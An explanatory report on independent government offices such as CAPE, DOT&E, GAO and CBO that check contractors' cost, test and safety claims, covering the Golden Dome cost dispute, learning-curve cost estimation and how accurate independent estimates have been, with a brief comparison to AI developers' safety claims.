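# Independent government offices that check the claims of contractors and AI developers

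## Why governments check what contractors and developers tell them

An independent analytic office is a public body that tests what firms and officials claim about a product or project, and answers to neither the firm nor the officials running the programme. The US Department of Defense has two such offices. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) makes its own forecasts of what new weapons will cost. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees trials of whether those weapons work when ordinary troops use them. Both exist because governments buy, fund and license complicated products and projects largely on the word of people who benefit from approval.

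Governments stake a great deal of money on what contractors tell them. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying its costliest weapons, and its major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the costliest programmes have consistently overrun their cost estimates and delivery dates since 1990. The problem is much older, though. In 1794 Congress authorised six large frigates for the new navy, and after delays and overruns the government settled for three.

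### What the seller knows and what it gains

Contractors design and build the Pentagon's major weapons, so they know how finished a design is, how many hours the work is taking and what their suppliers charge. The government mostly knows what the contractor reports. *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox 2011), an official Army history by a former assistant secretary of the Army, adds that the officers on the government's side have often been pilots, ship captains or tank commanders with little experience of industry. Competition doesn't close this gap for long, because the firm that develops a weapon normally gets the first production contract and often the later ones, leaving the government with no rival price to compare after the opening contest.

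The same firm has good reason to be optimistic. A low estimate helps it win the contract. After that, higher costs do it little harm, because the two sides negotiate profit largely as a percentage of estimated cost, and its spending on one contract usually becomes the starting point for pricing the next. The government also rarely terminates a contract for default, because government and industry managers have usually made the decisions together and it is hard to say who failed.

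By 2009 the results were bad enough for the Senate to take up legislation. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *Acquisition of Major Weapons Systems by the Department of Defense* (2009), the chairman, Carl Levin, said that the Pentagon's 95 major programmes had exceeded their research and development budgets by an average of 40 per cent and were running almost two years late. He also read out a memo in which John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, traced a number of the overruns to "artificially low cost estimates" and optimistic schedules at the start of full development.

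Overruns alone do not prove that anyone deliberately underestimated costs. Forecasting the cost of a machine nobody has built is hard, and Levin also blamed immature technology and changes of plan mid-programme. But honest errors ought to fall on both sides of the true cost, and most of these estimates fall below it. Fox cites evidence from the 1980s that about nine programmes in ten exceeded their first estimate, even after allowing for inflation and changed quantities. The way proposals are chosen could explain some of this without any dishonesty. If several teams estimate in good faith and the cheapest-looking proposal wins, the winner will tend to be the team that underestimated most. Whether or not anyone was dishonest, the government's estimate is probably too low, so it has reason to want a second one from somebody who is not competing for the work.

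### Why the programme office is a poor judge

The programme office, the government team that manages a purchase, deals with the contractor constantly but may not catch these problems, because its superiors judge it by the programme's progress. GAO's *Lasting Change in Weapons Acquisition*, a 1992 review that drew on fifteen years of its earlier work, describes a programme manager's strongest motivation as keeping the programme moving and protecting it from interruption. A realistic cost estimate works against that because, in a fixed budget, a higher figure either endangers the programme or takes money from another one. Bad test results are equally unwelcome, and GAO noted that how candid a military service is about them depends on how the programme's critics could use them.

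Serious flaws in the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, came to light before it was fielded, and the Pentagon cancelled it. The Air Force fielded the B-1B bomber with defensive electronics that had never met their requirements. People in the procurement system often counted the B-1B as the greater success.

Programme sponsors can also keep bad news from their own superiors. Fox recounts that when the Secretary of Defense reviewed the major aircraft programmes in April 1990, the Navy withheld accurate information about the state of its A-12 aircraft. Even when an unwelcome analysis surfaces, it may not change the decision. A Pentagon study in 1991 identified an alternative to the Milstar communications satellite that would cost several billion dollars less over its lifetime. The department stayed with Milstar, citing the alternative's higher development risk, although its own study had rated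 the risks as equal.

Pentagon officials who discussed the 1992 findings with GAO rejected the diagnosis. They blamed a lack of discipline and the pressures of the Cold War, and said they had already taken major steps to restore discipline. The dispute affects whether an independent office is worth having. If the cause is slack management, better managers and firmer rules should fix it, and a separate office is just another layer of review. But new rules won't reduce the bias if people are responding sensibly to what their jobs reward. I think the later record favours GAO, because the Cold War ended and repeated reforms followed, yet in 2026 the auditors were still finding "overly optimistic time frames".

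GAO applied its account of incentives to everyone. Members of Congress have constituents who build weapons, and in the 1992 budget key committees kept supporting the V-22 aircraft and the Seawolf submarine after the Pentagon had decided to drop them. Critics and independent agencies also benefit from big programmes, because arguing about them reinforces the critics' role. An independent office has incentives too, but it has no stake in the survival of the particular programme it is checking.

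### What a claim is about, and who in government needs to know

Sellers make claims about what a product will cost, whether it works and whether it is safe, and the checking differs in each case.

A cost claim is a forecast, and the actual cost is known only years after the decision the forecast was meant to inform. A checker therefore has to compare the claim with what similar projects have cost.

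A test can show whether a product works now if the test resembles real use, but much testing does not. Developmental testing compares a prototype with its technical specifications, and the manufacturer may run it. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable when used by "typical military users". US law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

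A claim of safety is harder to check because it is mostly a claim that something will not happen. A device that fails once in a hundred uses has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty trials without a fault, so a clean record in those trials is weak evidence that it is safe. A tester can also get a clean record by leaving the hazard out of the test. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel, James Burton, struggled for years to get the Army to fire live antitank weapons at its Bradley fighting vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in combat. POGO notes that until 1986 no law explicitly required tests with live rounds.

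A government's ability to check claims also depends on its role. As a buyer, it can write access to data into the contract and refuse to pay, but it wants the product, and part of the government has usually promised it to somebody. A licensing regulator, such as a nuclear or medicines authority, is in a stronger position in one respect, because it doesn't need the product and the firm can't proceed without its permission. It still works largely from studies supplied by the applicant, so some regulators carry out confirmatory analysis, in which they calculate a submitted result themselves. An adviser to a legislature, such as GAO, can report and recommend but has no purchase or licence to withhold. Its information also tends to come from the people it is examining. For the 2026 assessment of 104 weapon programmes, GAO collected programme documents, sent questionnaires to the programme offices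 and interviewed defence officials.

### The parts of an independent analytic office

These offices are independent of the seller and the programme office, but not of the government. CAPE reports to the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary. It has no direct decision authority and no vested interest in how any programme turns out, according to the Pentagon's own account of the office, *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2023). This arrangement protects a secretary from overly optimistic subordinates, but gives Congress and the public much less protection if the secretary is too optimistic.

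Taken apart, such an office has six working parts.

1. Access to evidence. An office that sees only the seller's summary can do little more than repeat it. DOT&E has a legal right to records, data and modelling information, and may place observers at tests, as the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139* sets out. CAPE runs a system that collects contractors' proprietary cost data.

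2. Its own estimate. An independent cost estimate is a forecast of a programme's cost by an office outside the programme's chain of command. CAPE conducts or reviews one for every major weapons programme, as Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) explains.

3. Its own test. "Own" needs some qualification at the Pentagon, where the military services conduct most operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results.

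4. Re-analysis, which means taking the developer's data and working through them again. When GAO did this with the Army's 1990 tests of an air-defence missile system, it found that the Army had left the missile firings out of its calculation of how often the system was available for use. Those firings were the only occasions on which the whole system had been running. The Army had also omitted at least 145 hours of unscheduled maintenance. Both omissions made the system look more dependable than it was.

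5. A route to the decision. The finding has to reach whoever decides, in time, without a programme official softening it on the way. DOT&E's director may write directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and the Pentagon may not move to full production of a major weapon until Congress has the test report. Outsiders have lost some of their view of this work: Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of the public versions in August 2026.

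6. Protected appointments, money and staff. The President appoints DOT&E's director with the Senate's consent, and may dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The statute also calls for sufficient staff, though that did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from ordering a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in 2025, a figure given in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

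Neither Pentagon office has the full set. CAPE does not test weapons, and DOT&E does not price them.

### How the Pentagon came to have these offices

The American model developed in four steps over nearly fifty years. In 1961 Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, became Secretary of Defense and began to centralise control of the department. He gave the Office of Systems Analysis, a new staff of young civilian and military analysts, a large say in which of the services' proposals went ahead. Earlier secretaries had relied far more on each service's case for its own weapons.

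The cost group came out of that staff, whose analysts had been comparing official estimates with forecasts based on the recorded costs of earlier weapons. On 2 December 1971 they briefed the Deputy Secretary, David Packard, whom Congress had recently criticised over cost growth. Acquisition Talk's *The birth of independent government cost estimation*, quoting a history of the group by Donald Srull, reports that Packard was especially interested in a chart on the F-14 fighter, whose official estimates had risen to roughly the analysts' existing figures. Five days later Packard signed a memo requiring an independent estimate at each major programme review. In January 1972 the Secretary, Melvin Laird, created the Cost Analysis Improvement Group to continue the work.

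Congress created the test office in 1983. POGO attributes the decision to years of embarrassing failures in weapons including the Sergeant York and the M16 rifle, which had jammed in combat with deadly results. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after the dispute over the Bradley.

CAPE followed in 2009. Levin and Senator John McCain had proposed a director of independent cost assessment who could ensure that estimates were "fair, reliable, and unbiased". The *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009*, which passed unanimously, put the cost group and the successor to Systems Analysis under one director, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. A secretary had set up the offices of 1961 and 1972, and a later secretary could have closed them, but DOT&E and CAPE were created by statutes that only Congress can repeal.

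According to CAPE, several other federal agencies have formed analysis groups on the same model. Other countries have set up variants to examine defence and public works costs, and nuclear and medicines regulators have developed their own ways of re-running an applicant's calculations.

Developers of advanced AI systems now make safety claims too, such as that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards will prevent misuse. The developer typically holds most of the evidence, has run many of the tests and profits from release. A government that relies on such a claim is in much the same position as a government buying weapons. This is also the kind of claim that trials without failures do least to settle.

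## Obtaining contractors' data and records

An independent office has to obtain records from the contractor or the programme office before it can begin its estimates, tests and re-analyses. Neither has much reason to hand over records that might hurt the programme. A government that wants a real check therefore has to settle which records the office needs and what happens to a firm or official who withholds them.

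### The records an office needs

For cost forecasts, the most useful records are the actual costs of past programmes, broken down by component and type of work. Without them an analyst can only compare one forecast with another. In the Department of Defense's *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities* (2017), CAPE described its efforts to collect these figures systematically again. By then contractors could send detailed costs straight from their accounting systems, and CAPE was building a central database for analysts who had typically gathered data separately. It was still extending collection to maintenance contracts, work the government did itself and contracts with no fixed quantity.

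CAPE also reported that the gap between its cost estimates and the military services' had narrowed significantly since 2009, compared with the decade before, and credited the better data. That explanation is plausible, but CAPE was judging its own project. Two estimates can also converge without either getting closer to the weapon's final cost, particularly if both sets of analysts use the same database.

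To check a test, an office needs the raw records, including those from runs that went badly. GAO could hardly have found that missile firings were missing from the Army's 1990 air-defence figures if it had seen only the Army's summary. Design files also help, because an analyst who knows a weapon's weight, software and performance can choose suitable older weapons to compare it with.

An office also needs to talk to engineers, who can explain things that aren't in the files, such as why a test stopped early or which part of a design is still preliminary. On secret programmes, its analysts also need security clearances and secure premises. Officials can prevent a check by clearing very few people, a problem that arose with the Navy's A-12 aircraft.

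### How governments compel disclosure

The main American law on contract prices is the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. It requires a contractor negotiating a large contract without competition to give the government the facts behind its price, such as suppliers' quotes and the labor hours its last batch took, and to certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If auditors later find that defective data raised the price, the government can recover the excess with interest. If the contractor knew the data were defective, the government can also charge a penalty equal to the excess.

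Certified price data cannot replace an independent estimate, partly because certification covers facts but not judgement. A contractor can supply accurate figures for past labour hours and still forecast that the next batch will take implausibly few hours.

A standard clause in negotiated federal contracts lets GAO examine the contractor's records of the work and interview its current employees about them, although the contractor need not create records it would not normally keep. But a right to data helps little if officials leave it out of the contract or don't exercise it. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to build a system for tracking the technical data it needs to maintain major weapons, and for checking that contractors comply with their contracts. In their explanatory statement, lawmakers blamed the shortage of data on the Pentagon's planning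 and weak inspection, and did not fault the law.

Britain has a separate regime for defence contracts that the government awards without competition. The Defence Reform Act 2014 applied it to contracts worth at least £5 million. The contractor receives its allowable costs plus a regulated rate of profit, and must be able to show that each cost is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable. It reports its costs at the start, during the work and at the end, and the Ministry of Defence can fine it for failing to report. Officials can use these reports to compare the forecast with the outcome, whereas American certification concerns what the contractor knew on the day the two sides agreed a price. Either side can take a pricing dispute to the Single Source Regulations Office, an independent body that the Act created.

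Licensing authorities can make access a condition of operating, so they don't have to bargain for it as a buyer does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to give its resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have. Medicines regulators can ask for patient-level trial data as a condition of approval.

### The higher thresholds of 2026

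The same 2026 act reduced what many American contractors must hand over. For Pentagon contracts signed after 30 June 2026, it raised the threshold for certified price data from $2.5 million to $10 million, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act’s Substantial Impact*. It also told procurement officials to relax the cost accounting standards, the rules on how contractors assign costs to government work. The threshold for full coverage was to rise from $50 million to $100 million, and the threshold for the lighter version from $2.5 million to $35 million.

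Supporters of the change argue that these rules deter firms. A commercial company may lack the kind of accounting system the Pentagon expects and decide that building one is not worth the trouble. If easier rules bring in more bidders, competition could save money that audits would otherwise have to recover. But the act also lets contracting officers award contracts of up to $100 million without competition and without a senior official's approval, up from $10 million. For those contracts, the government may have less data and no competing price to compare.

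Major weapons contracts are far larger than $10 million, so the new threshold will rarely exempt the lead contractor. The threshold also rises for subcontracts, which can make up much of a weapon's cost, and the change will affect them more.

The act also exempts "nontraditional" contractors from providing certified price data altogether, and from rules on accounting and estimating systems. A firm qualifies if it has had no Pentagon contract under the full accounting standards for at least a year. Raising the threshold for full coverage therefore widens this exemption too. A firm doing $80 million of such work a year could now fall below the threshold and, after a year, count as nontraditional. A senior contracting official can set the exemption aside, but the Secretary of Defense must then notify Congress and describe what officials did to avoid having to do so, which shifts the paperwork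 from the firm that withholds the data to the officials who ask for it.

Briefing Papers points out that the act does not specify what auditors will rely on when they examine such a firm's costs. The exemptions don't cover the cost reports that CAPE collects, but the reliability of those reports depends on the firm's underlying accounts.

### When sellers disclose without being forced

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers have good reason to volunteer their records. Where those conditions hold, the government would not need to compel sellers to hand them over.

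Suppose five sellers offer products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each seller knows what its own product is worth, but buyers know only the range. A seller can prove its product's worth at no cost or stay silent, but cannot fake the proof. If everyone stays silent, buyers will pay the average, 60. The sellers of the two best products can get a higher price by disclosing, so they do. The remaining products are worth 40 on average, so the seller of the 60 product discloses too. That lowers the average to 30, so the seller of the 40 product also discloses. Only the seller of the worst product has no reason to disclose, so buyers can correctly infer that a silent seller's product is worth little.

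This depends on the proof being cheap. If it costs a seller 25, the two best sellers still disclose, keeping 75 and 55. The seller of the 60 product would keep only 35, which is less than the 40 it gets by staying silent with the bottom two. Buyers then pay 40 for each of these three products, though their worth varies widely. If nobody can check claims at all, every seller will claim 100, so buyers will learn nothing from the claims and pay 60 for every product.

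An independent office can help even the firms it checks by making it cheaper for them to prove their claims. If it cut the cost in this example from 25 to 5, every seller but the worst would again disclose. The result also depends on the buyer being willing to pay less, or walk away, when a seller discloses nothing. A defence ministry with a single supplier and a promised delivery date often can't do either. A buyer can also infer less from silence if the seller may have an innocent reason for it, such as military secrecy.

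### Golden Dome

All of these difficulties came up in 2026 over Golden Dome, the missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its two official cost figures measure different things.

In a statement to a Senate subcommittee in April, Guetlein (2026), the general who runs the programme, put its cost at about $185 billion "through delivery in 2035". That figure covers the system that the Pentagon intends to build, whose detailed design it has not published. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for Congress, estimated a cost of about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars for development, deployment and 20 years of operation. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (CBO, 2026) explains that CBO could not price the Pentagon's design because it did not have it, so it priced a notional system that would meet the President's executive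 order.

CBO also suggested that the Pentagon might be expecting to pay for part of the shield from other accounts, such as the services' missile budgets. A programme official asked for more time to say what the $185 billion includes, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post relaying a news agency's report.

Most of CBO's total is for interceptors in space, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* explains. CBO's system needs 7,800 of them to hit ten long-range missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, because they must orbit low, where each one is within reach of a launch site only briefly. Atmospheric drag brings each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000. At an average of $22 million each, that is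 about $660 billion.

Because CBO published its assumptions, anyone can make a fairer comparison. The first 7,800 interceptors would cost about $172 billion at CBO's price, leaving $13 billion of the Pentagon's budget for everything else. The shorter period therefore can't explain the whole gap. The Pentagon must be planning fewer interceptors, expecting to pay far less for each, or drawing on other budgets. If each interceptor cost half as much, CBO's 20-year total would still be about $860 billion.

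Within days of the report, Guetlein argued in Breaking Defense's *CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026) that CBO had taken old technology, built to defend particular points overseas, and multiplied it across the whole country, when defending the homeland calls for a different design. He also allowed that the analysts were "not necessarily wrong". His objection is reasonable if the technology really has become much cheaper, since past costs would then be a poor guide. But Guetlein acknowledged that he had yet to prove a complete space-based interceptor or show that it was affordable in large numbers, and said that the Pentagon would not pursue interceptors that cost too much. The programme therefore has a firm total even though the price of what may be its most expensive part is unproven.

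Outside experts were divided over how far to rely on CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), stressed that CBO had assumed the number and type of interceptors, and credited it for admitting that it didn't know what the system would cost. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, had earlier estimated that enough space interceptors to stop five missiles would cost roughly $1 trillion over two decades (Defense One, 2026), which offers some support for CBO's figure. The total could exceed $1.2 trillion, because CBO's estimate leaves out some costs, including land purchases and interceptors for later stages of a missile's flight, according to Payload's *CBO Puts $1.2T Price Tag on Golden Dome*.

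The two sides also disagreed about whether CBO had asked the programme office for information. In Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026), published in May, Guetlein says that CBO "didn't come and ask us what we're building", and that the intelligence threat kept the programme from publishing more. CBO would not comment at the time. In August David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security work, said that CBO had asked for briefings and the programme office had refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). Mosher gave no dates for the requests in that article, so both accounts could be true if CBO first asked after publishing its estimate.

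Mosher added that a briefing probably wouldn't have changed the $1.2 trillion estimate, because CBO was costing the system the executive order called for. But the refusals did prevent an independent estimate of the system the Pentagon is actually building. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish that design, though a weaker reason to withhold it from analysts with security clearances. The preface to CBO (2000), a paper on an earlier missile shield, thanked the Pentagon's missile defence organisation and test sites for "invaluable help".

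CBO had little power to force disclosure. The 1974 law that created it tells federal agencies to supply the material it needs but doesn't let it penalize those that don't, whereas GAO can sue. CBO got its first briefing five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September, according to *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026).

Congress, the buyer in this case, had not withheld money because of the missing information. The year before, it had given Golden Dome $24.4 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. Senate appropriators did cut the next request, for $17 billion, in a draft bill of November 2026. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success.

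## Making an independent cost estimate

An analyst with records of what earlier weapons cost can forecast the price of a new one without relying on the contractor's forecast. The two forecasts can differ widely, as they did for the F-14 fighter, the case that helped persuade David Packard to require independent forecasts in 1971. *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition* (Lofgren 2017) reports that Grumman's 1969 proposal put the aircraft's cost at as little as a quarter of what government analysts had estimated from earlier aircraft. By the end of 1970, the official estimate of the airframe's cost per pound had risen to three to four times its early 1969 level, close to the analysts' original figure. Packard had a chart showing this rise, and the analysts had similar histories for the C-5A transport and the F-111 strike aircraft.

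The chart was good evidence that the early official figures were far too low, because the people with most reason to keep them low had raised them. It was weaker evidence that the analysts' method would work on other weapons, because the analysts wanted the Pentagon to adopt the method and had picked the examples. Acquisition Talk adds that the F-14 forecast drew on the costs of the F-111, a badly run programme. Such forecasts could build one programme's waste into the next one's budget.

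### Describing the weapon and choosing comparisons

In this method, called parametric estimating, analysts divide a weapon into parts and relate the cost of each part to something measurable, such as an engine's thrust. The F-15, an Air Force fighter, was one of the first aircraft to be estimated this way under Packard's order. In 1972 the Air Force's analysts and the new cost group in the Secretary's office each estimated the cost of the programme, which was to produce 729 aircraft. The following year, GAO compared their results with the official figure.

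| Millions of dollars | Official figure, June 1972 | Air Force analysts | Cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,754 | 1,754 | 2,064 |
| Airframes | 2,080 | 2,238 | 2,744 |
| Engines | 1,439 | 1,555 | 1,988 |
| Electronics and weapons | 1,422 | 1,420 | 1,606 |
| Support and spares | 1,107 | 1,121 | 1,324 |
| Total | 7,802 | 8,088 | 9,726 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in scope. The cost group included $311 million for improving the engine after it passed its qualification test, while the other two columns leave out $244 million of such work. Most of the rest comes from choices that analysts have to make in any estimate.

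Cost analysts begin with a description of what the government plans to buy, including its weight, materials, software, quantity and delivery dates. The programme office supplies this description, and the analysts are rarely equipped to redo the engineering behind it. Boito, Conley and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding Operating and Support Cost Analysis for Major Programs*, a RAND report for CAPE, found that analysts typically spend four to six months on an estimate, most of it asking specialists how the new system differs from its predecessor.

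Even an estimator who is independent of the programme office can produce a poor estimate by relying on its overly optimistic description of a weapon. Boito and colleagues found that, for a few of the most expensive programmes, estimates of what each unit would cost to operate and maintain had doubled or tripled since the first forecast. The early technical inputs had often overstated how reliable and easy to maintain the weapon would be. These cases aren't typical, because the researchers had picked programmes with very large lifetime support bills.

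Next, the analysts choose earlier systems for comparison. For the F-15's airframe, the cost group used a RAND model built on 29 military aircraft, including jet bombers and piston-engined transports. The Air Force team used only the F-101 and the F-4, both fighters from the F-15's manufacturer. These two were much more like the F-15, but with so small a sample, anything unusual about either one distorts the forecast. The larger sample was less sensitive to any one aircraft, but it included some that had little in common with a supersonic fighter. GAO saw no assurance that either set was better.

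Raw costs from different decades aren't comparable, so the analysts normalise them by restating every cost in a single year's prices and removing differences in what each figure covers. On the F-15, people disagreed about whether the weights and costs of the comparison airframes still included electronics that the contractor had supplied. The analysts had scaled many other costs to the airframe, so a mistake there would have spread through the whole estimate.

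### Quantity and the learning curve

The analysts also have to normalise for quantity. Weapons usually get cheaper to build as the workforce gains experience, and a learning curve describes how fast. On a curve with an 80 per cent slope, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of a unit to 80 per cent of what it was. If the first unit costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million and the eighth about $51 million. The general formula is:

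cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^b, where b = log2(slope)

For an 80 per cent slope, b is about −0.322, and unit 100 costs about $22.7 million. For an 88 per cent slope, which means slower learning, b is about −0.184, and unit 100 costs about $42.8 million. So raising one assumption by eight percentage points nearly doubles the estimated cost of unit 100. The whole batch of 100 would cost about $3.3 billion with the 80 per cent slope and $5.2 billion with the 88 per cent slope.

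By the tenth unit, the two curves would give costs of about $48 million and $65 million, so the factory's records would soon show which was right. But the government commits to full development years before anyone builds a tenth unit, so the analysts have to take the slope from past programmes. The choice of comparison aircraft therefore affects the estimate twice. For the F-15, the two fighters the Air Force used for comparison implied faster learning than the cost group's 29 aircraft did, and GAO attributed $113 million of the $506 million gap in airframe costs to that difference.

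The same formula lets analysts compare programmes of different sizes. Suppose the 400th unit of an older fighter cost $40 million in today's prices. On an 80 per cent curve, its 100th unit, two doublings earlier, would have cost $62.5 million. If the government plans to buy only 100 new fighters, an analyst who used $40 million as the price of the last one would set the estimate far too low.

### From past costs to a decision

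Once the past costs are comparable, the analysts fit an equation to them. If the best fit for airframes were cost = a × weight^0.8, for instance, an airframe twice as heavy would cost about 74 per cent more. They do the same for the engines, electronics and other parts, and add up the results. The equation is reliable only for weapons that resemble those in the data. The F-15 contained more titanium than the 29 aircraft in the cost group's sample, so the group added a correction it had worked out from the SR-71, a spy plane.

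CAPE's *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2020) covers three other basic methods. An analyst can adjust the cost of one similar system, price the labour and materials task by task, or project forward from the cost of units already built. The last method is available only once production is under way, but it then usually gives the best estimate.

A single cost figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. GAO put the normal statistical error of parametric estimates at up to 33 per cent, and had already recommended that officials present costs as ranges. Analysts now often draw an S-curve, which plots the chance that a programme will cost no more than each possible budget. If the central estimate is $10 billion and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2.5 billion, the programme has an even chance of costing no more than $10 billion and about an 84 per cent chance of costing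 no more than $12.5 billion.

The width of that range depends heavily on whether the parts of a weapon tend to overrun together. Suppose ten parts are each expected to cost $1 billion, with a standard deviation of $250 million per part. If their errors are unrelated, many of them cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only about $0.8 billion. If the errors all move together, perhaps because the same inexperienced workforce is building every part, the standard deviation of the total is $2.5 billion. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the errors are unrelated will give the decision-maker much too narrow a range. This kind of calculation also doesn't account for a badly chosen comparison or a misleading description of the weapon.

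Before the decision, the analysts compare their estimate with that of the military service buying the weapon. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005), a study the Pentagon commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes how this worked in the 1980s and 1990s. The service's figure was the default. As a rule of thumb, cost became an issue only if the independent figure for some major part of the cost was more than 10 per cent higher than the service's. The analysts then had to argue about particulars, such as the slope of the learning curve or the provision for spare parts. If they convinced the Pentagon's head of acquisition on one of them, the service might have to budget for that item at the higher figure.

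The U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval* bars the responsible official from approving full engineering development or production of a major weapon without considering an independent estimate that CAPE's director has conducted or approved. The estimate must cover costs over the weapon's whole life, including operation, support and trained staff, whichever budget pays for them. The U.S. Code also requires an independent estimate before the Pentagon certifies a programme to continue after a severe cost overrun, and before it signs a contract for a military construction project worth more than $500 million.

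In December 2024 Congress stopped requiring an estimate at an earlier stage, when a programme starts to mature its technology. Estimates are least reliable at that stage, so the loss of accuracy is small, but that is also when a programme is easiest to change or stop.

The official must consider CAPE's figure but can reject it. Under Pentagon policy, however, the department budgets major programmes at CAPE's estimate unless the official specifically approves another one, according to *Cost Estimation/Affordability*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff. The guide also notes that officials may not use these estimates in contract negotiations, where a contractor who learned that the government expected to pay more could ask for more.

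### How accurate the estimates have been

McNicol and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had directly compared independent estimates with what the weapons went on to cost, even though the Pentagon had used such estimates for more than thirty years. They called this remarkable, but missing records probably explain it. They started with 63 programmes approved for full development between 1985 and 1998, and could not find the cost group's report for 15 of them. For another 18, they found either the independent estimate or the service's, but not both. Five more were unusable for various reasons, which left 25.

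Some older reports contained no independent figure, only a judgement of how risky the service's estimate was. The sample therefore leans towards later years, with 17 of the 25 programmes dating from 1994 or after.

The researchers looked only at procurement costs, not development costs. They compared each estimate with the later cost after adjusting for inflation, changes in the number bought and features the service had chosen to add. They rated an estimate acceptable if the later cost was within 25 per cent of it. The upper limit came from a 1982 law under which the Pentagon must justify continuing a programme whose unit cost has grown by more than 25 per cent, while the lower limit was arbitrary. Some of the later costs weren't final, because the data ran to 2001, when the totals for programmes such as the F-22 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine still included years of planned spending.

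| | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 10 per cent of each other (17 programmes) | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Independent estimate over 10 per cent higher (8 programmes): service's figure | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 8 programmes: independent estimate | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 17 cases where the two estimates roughly agreed, 14 proved acceptable, but only ten of those had costs within the band. In the other four, costs had grown by more than 25 per cent, and the researchers counted them as acceptable because they blamed the growth on something other than the estimate, such as a change of plan or poor management. They warned that if they were wrong about all four, the success rate would drop from about 80 per cent to 60.

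In a larger Pentagon database, 91 of 138 programmes approved between 1970 and 1997 (66 per cent) stayed within 25 per cent of their approved cost. On the raw numbers, programmes whose two estimates agreed were no more predictable than the rest. This may be because the estimates were not very separate. Until 1992 the cost group mainly reviewed the service's figure and replaced the parts it objected to, so the two matched whenever it had no objection.

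Disagreement between the estimates was more informative. In eight programmes, the independent estimate was more than 10 per cent higher than the service's. The service's figure proved too low in six of them, and the other two were false alarms. Eight cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 3 to 65 per cent.

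The independent estimates were better at identifying the direction of the service's error than at predicting the final cost. In two of the six cases, the independent figure was well above the service's but still too low. In the other four, the researchers could not properly calculate cost growth because two programmes had used unprecedented contracts, the Pentagon had cancelled one during development, and one had won approval only after a restructuring. They rated these four independent estimates acceptable because each had identified a major reason why the service's figure would prove wrong. An official could reasonably treat a large gap between the two estimates as a warning, but should be wary of taking the higher figure as the likely cost.

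### Whether a bigger budget gets spent

Opponents of budgeting at the independent figure often argue that the estimate is self-fulfilling, because the contractor and the service will find ways to use any extra money. The weapon would then cost more, even though the recorded overrun would be smaller. A check against final costs, like the one McNicol and colleagues made, could therefore make the independent estimate look more accurate than it was.

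They replied that a realistic estimate has little slack, since the manager and contractor can stay within it only by working hard to contain costs. They also looked for evidence that programmes had too much money, reasoning that officials might later take some away from such a programme without cutting what they were buying, or the service might add features without asking for more money.

Only one of the 25 programmes had clearly received a procurement budget based entirely on the independent estimate, which was nearly double the service's own. The researchers looked for two signs that this budget was excessive and found neither. The service added features, but it received extra money for them. Even after allowing for those features, the weapon cost 20 to 25 per cent more than the independent estimate.

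This is some evidence against the objection, but it is a single case, and the test could miss ordinary inefficiency because a contractor with a generous budget might work less carefully and still overspend. McNicol and colleagues acknowledged that such slack would be hard to document, and thought it probably wasn't often a major factor. They suggested looking next at the 19 programmes in the larger database that had apparently come in at least 20 per cent under budget. If the services bought everything they had planned in those cases, the budgets were too generous, and researchers could see what happened to the spare money.

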